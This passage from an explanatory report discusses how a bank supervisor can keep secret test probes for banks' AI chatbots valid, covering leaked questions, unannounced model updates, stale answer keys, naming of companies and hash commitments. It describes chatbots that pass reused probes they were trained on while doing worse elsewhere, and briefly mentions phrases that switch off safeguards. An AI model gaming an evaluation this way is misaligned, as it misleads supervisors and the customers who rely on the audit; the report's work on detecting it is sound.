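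Researchers can sometimes detect a leak from the probabilities a model gives to each word. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026) does this with a stand-in model. The researchers train it on some of the benchmark's questions, learn how its probabilities differ between questions it has and hasn't seen, and look for the same difference in the suspected model. Several companies provide these probabilities through their APIs, but a bank's chat window doesn't show them. A supervisor who sees only the replies needs a simpler check, which compares replies to old probes with replies to new ones.

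### Changes to the system

Test results can become outdated well before the probes leak. New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and accepts the result for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examines whether results stay valid that long. In September 2025, Facchini had four language models decide whether to invest in a startup and how much, varying the founder's name and university but keeping the pitch the same.

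A year later, only one of the four models was still available in the same way. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and a hosting company had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the kind of access the audit used. OpenAI still offered GPT-4.1 under the same dated name, but it no longer behaved quite the same. The advantage it gave founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested, and it no longer offered more to founders with French names than to those with White American names.

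The evidence for the change in GPT-4.1 is good but not overwhelming. A joint test of nine effects found a difference that chance would produce about one time in 200, but no single effect passed the strictest test. Facchini also has no record of which model OpenAI's server reported using in 2025, only the code that requested GPT-4.1. Facchini repeated the test five weeks after the second audit and got much the same results from GPT-4.1.

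Other models changed faster. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in those five weeks, under the same name. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and from 8 October it redirected requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A bank that had built its chatbot on the older model at release would have been running a different model eight weeks later, without changing anything itself. Developers promised between zero and six months' notice, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the developer gave less than it had promised.

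The general direction of the bias lasted longer than its details. Every model, including the replacements, favoured elite founders in every round. A finding that all ten banks' chatbots share a fault may therefore stay true for longer than a finding about just one chatbot.

The same bias can also change into a form that an old test misses. DeepSeek's earlier model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who measured only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by more than two-thirds.

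Updates can also change a model's answers in unrelated subjects. The study of model updates found that training a model on medicine could change many of its answers about law while leaving its average accuracy on law the same. If a bank retrains its chatbot on fraud, the supervisor should compare the old and new replies to the debt probes one by one, because the overall failure rate could stay at 8% even if the chatbot now fails different questions.

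### Detecting unannounced changes

Supervisors would waste fewer probes if they knew when a system had changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a very cheap way to detect this. They send a model the letter "x" and ask for a reply of one token, which is a word or piece of a word. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary a little even between identical requests, so the researchers compare the averages from two batches of replies. They then shuffle the replies between the batches many times to see how often chance alone produces an equally large difference.

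In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single small step of extra training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two less accurate alternatives.

The team checked 189 API connections every hour, over more than four months in all, and found 37 suspected changes. That is about one change per connection every 14 months, but connections run by the hosting company Fireworks changed about twice a year, and the team found no changes on OpenAI's 19. None of the four companies the researchers asked confirmed a change. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly. The researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they probably missed some smaller changes.

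This method has limited use for a bank supervisor. Only 23% of the working connections on OpenRouter, a service that provides access to hundreds of models, returned the probabilities it needs. The method also can't tell a new model from new hardware. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheap method that needs only the model's outputs, which would suit a supervisor better.

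A bank can report only the model changes its supplier tells it about, so a reporting requirement, though simpler than probing, could miss some. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model named in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its customers are using. A supervisor that already sends a few probes every week can use them to catch unreported changes, and send the full set when the replies shift. Facchini similarly recommends a new audit when the model changes, rather than on a fixed date.

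### Tests that stop separating systems

A probe can also become too easy. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules players must work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

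The test couldn't separate models well at either end of that range. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the previous version, treats scores below 5% as too close to noise to mean much. In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on that version and its o4-mini 2.4%, so nobody could tell from those scores which was better. Nor can a test separate two models that both score 100%. With the standard set-up, scores on ARC-AGI-3 still have some room to rise.

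The ARC tests have become obsolete faster over time. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most models scored below 20% on the first version for five years, until 2024. The third version was the first major change of format since 2019, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), but a model with an adapted set-up got a perfect score on it after only eight months.

If all ten chatbots now correctly explain how missed payments affect a credit record, the bank supervisor has got what it wanted, even though its questions on the subject are no longer hard. It should keep a few of those probes in case an update brings the fault back, but it needs harder ones to compare the banks.

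American bank stress tests became less informative for a different reason. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, a 2015 working paper by Glasserman and Tangirala, examined the published results of four rounds that began in 2009. It found that the losses projected in 2013 and 2014 were "nearly perfectly correlated" for banks that took both tests. Anyone who knew the 2013 results could have predicted fairly well which banks would do worst in 2014. American Banker reported that this was partly because the Federal Reserve's models and the banks' balance sheets had stabilised.

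Predictable results can still be correct. If a bank holds the same loans as last year, a good test should produce a similar result. But the supervisor learns little from it, so Glasserman and Tangirala recommended more varied scenarios. If ten chatbots fail the same probes two rounds in a row, their supervisor should likewise add new subjects.

### Changes in the right answer

A probe can go stale because its correct answer changes. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*, one chatbot gave the threshold for declaring donations to political parties as £7,500. That was correct until November 2023, when the threshold rose to £11,180. A supervisor using an old answer key would have marked this reply correct and a reply with the new figure wrong.

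Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested how chatbots cope with such changes in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current or didn't recognise that a policy or figure had changed. Several also described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

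Full Fact also found a few clearly inconsistent answers. Ten weeks of daily testing yields 70 answers to each question from each chatbot, which is enough to separate random errors from a lasting change. If a chatbot is wrong on seven scattered days, it probably gives a bad answer about one time in ten. If it is right for 63 days and then wrong for the last seven, something has probably changed, and the supervisor knows on which day. A supervisor who tested only at the start and end could not tell these cases apart. However, daily testing gives the company 70 copies of each question, and Full Fact has now published its 22 questions with model answers.

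In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked models about false claims and fake images before and after it published fact checks on them, and counted 39 major errors in five months. Several models still gave false information after the fact check was online. Full Fact tested the models through APIs, so the public apps may have done better or worse. The trial suggests that a probe about a recent event may get easier once a reliable answer is online, but not for every system at once.

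NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, used new claims in each of its monthly tests of chatbots, which made progress hard to measure. When the failure rate fell in July 2025, its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) warned that this might be because there had been less breaking news that month. Its *August 2025 Anniversary Progress Report* (2025) found that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year before. But the chatbots had also stopped refusing to answer, and if refusals count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%.

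The chatbots seem to have done much better in August 2026 on 30 questions that NPR developed with NewsGuard for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Those questions covered only recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia, so part of the improvement may come from easier questions.

### Refreshing the probes

A supervisor can deal with this by replacing some probes each round and keeping the rest. Suppose it has 400 probes and replaces a quarter of them, chosen at random, every three months. Each probe has a 75% chance of surviving each replacement, so the number of original probes left after a year is:

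400 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 127

After two years of random replacement, about 40 of the original probes remain. The supervisor could instead retire the oldest 100 probes each round. It would write the same number of new probes, and a probe would still last four rounds on average, but none of the originals would be left after a year. Random replacement leaves 127 originals at that point, which the supervisor can use to compare this year's chatbots with last year's, but it also leaves some probes on companies' servers for a long time.

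The kept probes help the supervisor work out why results have changed. Suppose the ten chatbots failed 8% of the probes in spring and 11% in summer. If they still failed 8% of the 300 kept probes but 20% of the 100 new ones, the new probes are probably harder. If they failed 11% of both, the chatbots have probably become worse. Similarly, NewsGuard could have worked out whether a lower failure rate came from a quiet news month or better chatbots by repeating some of its earlier claims, as long as it allowed for fact checks published since.

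If each new probe takes two hours to write and check, 100 new probes a quarter take 200 hours, or about five weeks of one person's work. China's rules recommend updating question banks monthly, which would take far more time. Checking the answer key takes less time, and the supervisor should do it before every round. Staff can give each answer an expiry date, such as the day a new benefit rate takes effect.

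### Comparing fresh and reused probes

Kept probes are a poor guide if they have leaked, because a chatbot may pass them while getting worse at everything else. The supervisor can check for this by comparing each chatbot's results on reused and fresh probes. Suppose two banks' chatbots, A and B, get these results:

| Chatbot | Fails of 300 reused probes | Fails of 100 fresh probes | Gap | Fails of all 400 |
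|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 (6%) | 7 (7%) | 1 point | 25 |
| B | 9 (3%) | 12 (12%) | 9 points | 21 |

B looks slightly better than A overall, but only because it does so well on the questions it has received before. The standard error of B's gap is:

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 300 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 points

The gap is more than two and a half times its standard error. If B were equally likely to fail both kinds of probe, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

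That doesn't show that B has seen the reused probes, because the fresh ones may be harder. If they were harder for everyone, A should also have a large gap, and its gap is only one point. But A's gap is uncertain too. B's gap is 8 points larger than A's, with a standard error of about 4.5 points if the two chatbots' failures are unrelated, so chance could produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. If the other eight banks had the same one-point gap as A, the standard error would fall to about 3.5 points and the case against B would be much stronger.

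Even a clear gap doesn't prove that the bank did anything wrong. The bank may have trained on the probes deliberately, but B's developer may instead have trained on old conversations without knowing that they included probes. The bank may have corrected the faults that the supervisor reported after the last round. Or the fresh probes may include more questions about a topic that B handles badly, such as car loans. The supervisor should ask the bank what it changed, then send another set of fresh probes.

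The comparison can also fail to reveal a leak. If all ten chatbots run on base models trained on the old probes, all ten will do worse on the fresh ones, just as they would if the fresh ones were harder. The supervisor can prevent this confusion by writing the probes for several rounds at once and choosing at random which ones to hold back. The fresh probes should then be about as hard as the reused ones were when new, provided staff check that the answers are still right before sending the probes out.

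## What to keep secret and what to publish

A supervisor that writes new probes every quarter will want to keep them secret to protect the test. It also has to decide who may see each bank's results, and it may have no good reason to hide them, since that secrecy mainly protects the banks. Finally, it has to decide what to do with any dangerous or personal material in the replies.

### The probes, before and after a test

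Customers gain when the test questions stay secret beforehand, because the results then reflect the service they get. Banks with good chatbots gain too, since weaker rivals can't prepare theirs for the specific questions. Secrecy hurts banks that would have used the questions to find real faults. It also hurts customers whose bank, for fear of failing, stops its chatbot from discussing a whole subject, as can happen in Leitner and Williams' model.

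Companies receive each probe the first time a tester uses it on their servers, but the supervisor can keep the answer key secret. It can give the key away by accident if it uses an AI model to grade the replies, because the grader receives the question, the reply and the right answer together. If a company whose base models are under test hosts the grader, that company gets all three, which are more useful to it than the question alone. The supervisor can avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers.

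The supervisor has little reason to keep a retired probe secret. If it publishes the probe, researchers can check whether the question was fair and the official answer was right, and banks can look for similar faults. Critics may find mistakes that embarrass the supervisor, which is also a reason to publish. The supervisor should keep probes secret if it plans to use them again.

Publishing old questions can also reveal which systems answered them wrongly. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), a monthly NewsGuard report, gave only combined scores but printed one of the test questions, which was whether flight-tracking data showed that China had sent planes with military aid to Iran. Six of the 11 chatbots wrongly said yes. The report didn't name the six, but a reader could have put the same question to the leading chatbots that week and made a good guess.

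### Dangerous and personal replies

Some replies should stay confidential even if the supervisor publishes the rest. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, or a tester finds a phrase that switches off a product's safeguards, publishing the exchange would help attackers. Secrecy protects the public in these cases, but it also spares the provider embarrassment and may reduce the pressure to fix the fault.

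Software security researchers tell the company about a flaw privately, set a deadline, and publish once the company has had time to fix it. That works for a phrase that defeats one product's filter, but instructions for making a poison are just as dangerous after the fix. For those, the supervisor can publish the grade and a general description, and let a few vetted outsiders read the original.

Testers are less likely to see personal information if they use fictional customers, but a faulty chatbot might still show them a real customer's balance. The supervisor should then tell the bank at once, even if this exposes a covert account. European and British data protection law generally requires the bank to report such a breach within 72 hours of learning of it, and the bank may also have to tell the affected customer.

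### Four ways to report results

Private feedback suits the banks best. Each bank learns which replies were wrong and can fix its chatbot without bad publicity. But customers don't see the results, and outsiders can't tell whether the supervisor followed up.

If the supervisor publishes only totals, the public learns how common a fault is and every bank has a reason to check for it. But a customer who reads that two of ten chatbots give false information about credit records can't tell which two to avoid, and the other eight banks share the blame for a mistake they didn't make.

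Pseudonyms, such as the letters GAO used for platforms, also show how far apart the systems are. With ten banks, they offer little protection, because each bank can recognise its own results and outsiders can match distinctive replies to products. If each bank keeps its letter from year to year, one correct guess exposes a bank's whole record, but if the letters change every time, readers can't see whether any bank has improved.

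Naming the banks lets customers act on the results and gives each bank a reason to do better than its rivals. But a bank that was merely unlucky on forty probes could lose customers, so a supervisor that publishes names should also publish the margin of error and leave banks unranked when the test can't show a real difference between them.

### What happened after auditors named companies

The best-known evidence on naming companies comes from face analysis software. In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The software had to label photographs of members of parliament as male or female. It made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Their study, Gender Shades, named the companies when it became public in February 2018.

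Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original study had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The overall error rates were:

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% |
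| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% |

The named companies improved most on darker-skinned women, for whom their error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. In the second test, Amazon got 31.4% of those photographs wrong, and Kairos 22.5%. The researchers had not shared the photographs with any company between the two tests, so the named companies could not simply have trained their software on them. The study therefore kept its test photographs secret and published the results by company name, a combination a supervisor would probably want.

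The follow-up study can't show how much of the improvement came from naming companies. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too. The researchers also didn't choose these two at random. They added Amazon after learning that it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the original study.

The private warning may have had some effect. The researchers had sent the three companies the results, without company names, on 19 December 2017. IBM released its new version 66 days later, only two weeks after *The New York Times* reported the study, so it had probably started work before the publicity. But the companies knew the study would be published, and a private warning might have achieved less if they hadn't expected that.

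The study is also old and covered only five companies and one narrow task. Developers could reduce this kind of error by training on more varied photographs, but a bank may find it harder to stop a chatbot from giving misleading advice about debt.

NewsGuard's chatbot audits provide newer but weaker evidence. In the first year of the audits, NewsGuard published only combined scores. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defended this on the grounds that every major chatbot repeated false claims, and that singling out the worst would distract from industry-wide faults. That is a good reason to publish totals when all the chatbots fail on the same questions, but not to hide large differences between them.

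NewsGuard (2025) began naming chatbots in its audit results on 4 September 2025. It said it had kept the results anonymous to encourage the companies to collaborate, but that the stakes had "grown too high". After a year of audits, it also considered its data on each company robust enough to name them.

The average failure rate of 35% had not shown how widely the chatbots differed. According to Euronews (2025), Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 17% and Perplexity in 46%, up from none a year earlier. Someone choosing a chatbot to follow the news would have wanted to know these figures.

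The differences between some of the named chatbots were too small to mean much. Talbot and Olson's June audit used 30 replies from each chatbot. If the August audit also used 30, Claude repeated false claims in 3 replies, Gemini in 5 and Perplexity in 14. Chance could easily explain the difference between 3 and 5, but is unlikely to explain the one between 3 and 14.

It is unclear whether naming improved the chatbots. By January 2026 the overall rate had fallen to just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). But it had also been 28% in June 2025, before the naming, and each audit uses new false claims. To measure the effect, a supervisor could name a random half of the banks after one round and the rest after the next, then compare their improvement on fresh probes, though the banks named first would object.

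### What bank supervisors publish

Bank supervisors have sometimes published information about named banks and sometimes only totals. The Federal Reserve published its 2009 stress test results bank by bank, while the government promised capital to banks that couldn't raise it privately. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, suggest that the Federal Reserve probably published the results mainly to convince the market that this promise was credible, so the episode is weak evidence that disclosure works on its own. They also note that the Federal Reserve didn't reveal which banks borrowed from its special lending facilities during the crisis.

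The Bank of England decides how to publish stress test results based on how it will use them. Every other year, it expects to run a test that helps set large banks' capital requirements, and to publish each bank's results. It also runs exploratory exercises on new risks, such as its 2021 climate scenario, and is likely to publish only combined results for those. Banks probably have less reason to be defensive when an exercise won't raise their capital requirements or put them in the headlines.

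A supervisor of chatbots could follow the same pattern. It could publish only totals from the first round, while it learns which probes work, and give banks a deadline by announcing from the start that it will name them in the second.

Goldstein and Leitner also show how disclosing bank results can do harm. Suppose ten banks each need £100 million in cash to survive, and each has one asset to sell. Five of the assets are worth £120 million and five £90 million, but neither the buyers nor the banks know which are which. Buyers pay the average of £105 million, and all ten banks survive. If the regulator knows the values and publishes them, buyers will pay only £90 million for the weaker assets, and the five banks that hold them will probably fail. Economists call this loss of mutual protection the Hirshleifer effect.

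In worse times, disclosing nothing does more harm than disclosing everything. Suppose only three banks have assets worth £120 million and seven have assets worth £80 million. The average is £92 million, so if the regulator discloses nothing, no bank can raise the £100 million it needs. If it discloses everything, the three strong banks can. Six banks survive if the regulator gives the same high score to the three strong banks and three of the weak ones, because their assets are worth £100 million on average. If banks know their own condition, the strong ones may refuse to sell at the average price, and the regulator generally has to reveal more.

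This argument for hiding weakness mostly fails for chatbots. A bank with a bad chatbot doesn't become safer when customers can't tell it from other banks, and its customers keep getting bad advice.

Other drawbacks of disclosure are more relevant here. Goldstein and Leitner cite research showing that disclosure can make it harder for a regulator to collect information from banks, encourage managers to improve appearances, and lead people to rely too heavily on a public signal. A bank that expects bad publicity may be slow to provide a test account. Customers who see that a chatbot scored well on hardship questions may also trust it about pensions, which the supervisor never tested.

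*Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) lists disciplining supervisors as one of the benefits of disclosure. If the public knows that a bank's chatbot has failed three years in a row, the supervisor will have to explain why it hasn't acted.

### How a bank can contest a secret test

A bank can fairly complain if it loses customers or pays a fine because of probes it can't see, since the supervisor may have marked a correct reply wrong or asked about a product the bank doesn't sell. How much the bank should see depends on what the supervisor intends to do. The supervisor can ask questions based on a secret test, but it needs evidence the bank can challenge before imposing a penalty.

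British law requires the Financial Conduct Authority to give a firm written reasons and at least 14 days to respond before fining it. The regulator must generally also let the firm see the material it relied on, and other material that might undermine its decision. A fine based entirely on undisclosed test inputs would therefore be hard to defend.

The simplest remedy is to let companies reply before publication, which can correct mistakes but also uses up the probes they are shown. NPR asked the companies to comment on its test of foreign propaganda. Google objected that the questions were rare in normal use and that many "failed" answers contained useful context and links. Readers could weigh this objection because NPR had published its grading rules. After NPR shared failed searches with Microsoft, those searches no longer produced an AI summary, so repeating them would not show whether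 similar searches had improved.

A supervisor could show each bank only the probes its chatbot failed, but this would still expose most of the set. Suppose ten chatbots each fail 10% of forty probes, and their failures are unrelated. The number of probes that at least one bank sees is:

40 × (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 26

Each bank would see about four probes, but banks can share what they see, as Chinese AI companies did. If the chatbots fail many of the same probes, the supervisor has to reveal fewer.

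A better approach is to use secret probes to find a fault and new ones to prove it. If a chatbot does badly on the secret set, the supervisor writes forty more questions on the same subject, sends them to the chatbot, and gives the bank the new questions, replies, answer key and grades. The supervisor can't reuse these questions as secret probes, but they take only about 80 hours to write, at two hours each, and a second test was needed anyway to rule out bad luck. If the fault doesn't reappear, the supervisor has no case to publish.

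The supervisor should also record the exact time of each message, the account and the full reply. A bank can then check its own records to confirm that the conversation took place. It can't refute the finding just by asking again and getting a better answer. NewsGuard warns that repeating its audits weeks later will probably produce different replies, because the companies update their systems and reliable information appears online. It has given researchers newer questions on request so that they can check for the same weakness.

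An independent custodian, such as a public audit office or a retired judge with technical staff, could hold the questions, replies and grades for probes that must stay secret. In a dispute, the bank would explain how its chatbot should handle a subject, and the custodian would check whether the supervisor had graded it fairly. Another model comes from British competition cases, where a tribunal lets a company's outside lawyers and experts read confidential documents if they promise not to share them with the company. Under either model, the people who see the probe can't ask the bank's engineers about it, so they may miss a good defence. To keep the custodian independent, the supervisor should not be able to replace it after an unwelcome decision.

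### Proving that nobody changed the probes

Banks might also suspect the supervisor of choosing questions after the test to make them look bad. The supervisor can rule this out without revealing the questions in advance by using a hash function, which turns any computer file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters however long the file is. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint.

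The procedure has five steps:

1. The supervisor puts the probes, the answer key and the grading rules in one file, and adds a long string of random characters.
2. It runs the file through SHA-256.
3. It publishes the fingerprint, with the date, before it sends any probes.
4. It runs the test and keeps the file unchanged.
5. Once it has retired the probes, it publishes the file. Anyone can run SHA-256 on it and check that the result matches the fingerprint published earlier.

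The banks can't work out the probes from the fingerprint. To cheat, the supervisor would need two different files with the same fingerprint, so that it could choose between them after the test. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take more than 10<sup>38</sup> attempts, or about ten trillion years on a computer that made a billion billion attempts a second.

The random characters prevent a bank from guessing the question. If the supervisor took the fingerprint of only a short question, a bank could fingerprint thousands of likely questions about missed payments and look for a match. If the supervisor attached a long random string to the question first, the bank would have to guess the string as well.

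A supervisor that replaces only some of its probes each quarter needs a separate fingerprint for each probe. It can publish 400 fingerprints, each made with its own random string, and later reveal the 100 probes it has retired. Outsiders can check those 100 without learning anything about the other 300. The supervisor can also show one disputed probe to a custodian, who can confirm it belonged to the original set.

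If the supervisor draws forty probes from a pool of 4,000, a bank may suspect the supervisor of picking the hardest. To address this, the supervisor can number the probes and, on Monday, publish the pool's fingerprint and a formula for turning Saturday's lottery numbers into a choice of forty. Nobody can know the draw in advance, and outsiders can check it once the supervisor releases the pool.

A matching fingerprint proves only that the file hasn't changed; the questions may still be unfair or the official answers wrong. A dishonest supervisor could also publish fingerprints for five different sets and later reveal only the one that suited it, so it should publish exactly one numbered set for each round. It should also fingerprint the replies before anyone grades them, so that nobody can quietly drop an awkward one. Outsiders can't check anything until the supervisor releases the questions,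 so it should announce a release date along with the fingerprint.

### Other authorities, trade secrets and information requests

A fault in a base model may affect banks, insurers and public services in several countries, so supervisors have good reason to share what they find. The Dutch data protection authority did this when it sent its election findings to the European Commission. But each authority that receives the probes could leak them. A supervisor can often share a description of the fault and a few retired probes, and let the other authority write its own. If two authorities want to compare chatbots across borders, they need the same probes, and should first agree on who may see them and when to publish them.

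Banks may also claim that their results contain trade secrets. This claim is weak for replies from a public chat window, since any customer can get them. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets generally treats observing or testing a publicly available product as a lawful way to obtain information. The claim is stronger for documents that a bank hands over to explain a failure, or for replies that reveal the bank's private instructions to the chatbot. The supervisor can remove that material and still publish the score.

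In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 could restrict publication more than trade secrets do. It generally forbids the Financial Conduct Authority to disclose, without consent, confidential information it has received about a firm, with exceptions that include sharing with certain other authorities. The ban doesn't cover summaries from which nobody can identify a firm, so totals are the easiest results to publish. It is less clear whether the ban covers a reply that a covert tester got from a public chatbot, and a supervisor that plans to name banks should settle this before the first round.

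Anyone, including a bank or a journalist, can ask a British public authority for its probes under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The authority can refuse if disclosure would harm its work as a regulator, but it must weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure. Its case would be good for probes still in use and much weaker for those it retired years ago. The Act also lets an authority withhold information that it already intended to publish later, provided the delay is reasonable. A supervisor that has set a release date for its probes would therefore find it easier to refuse early requests.
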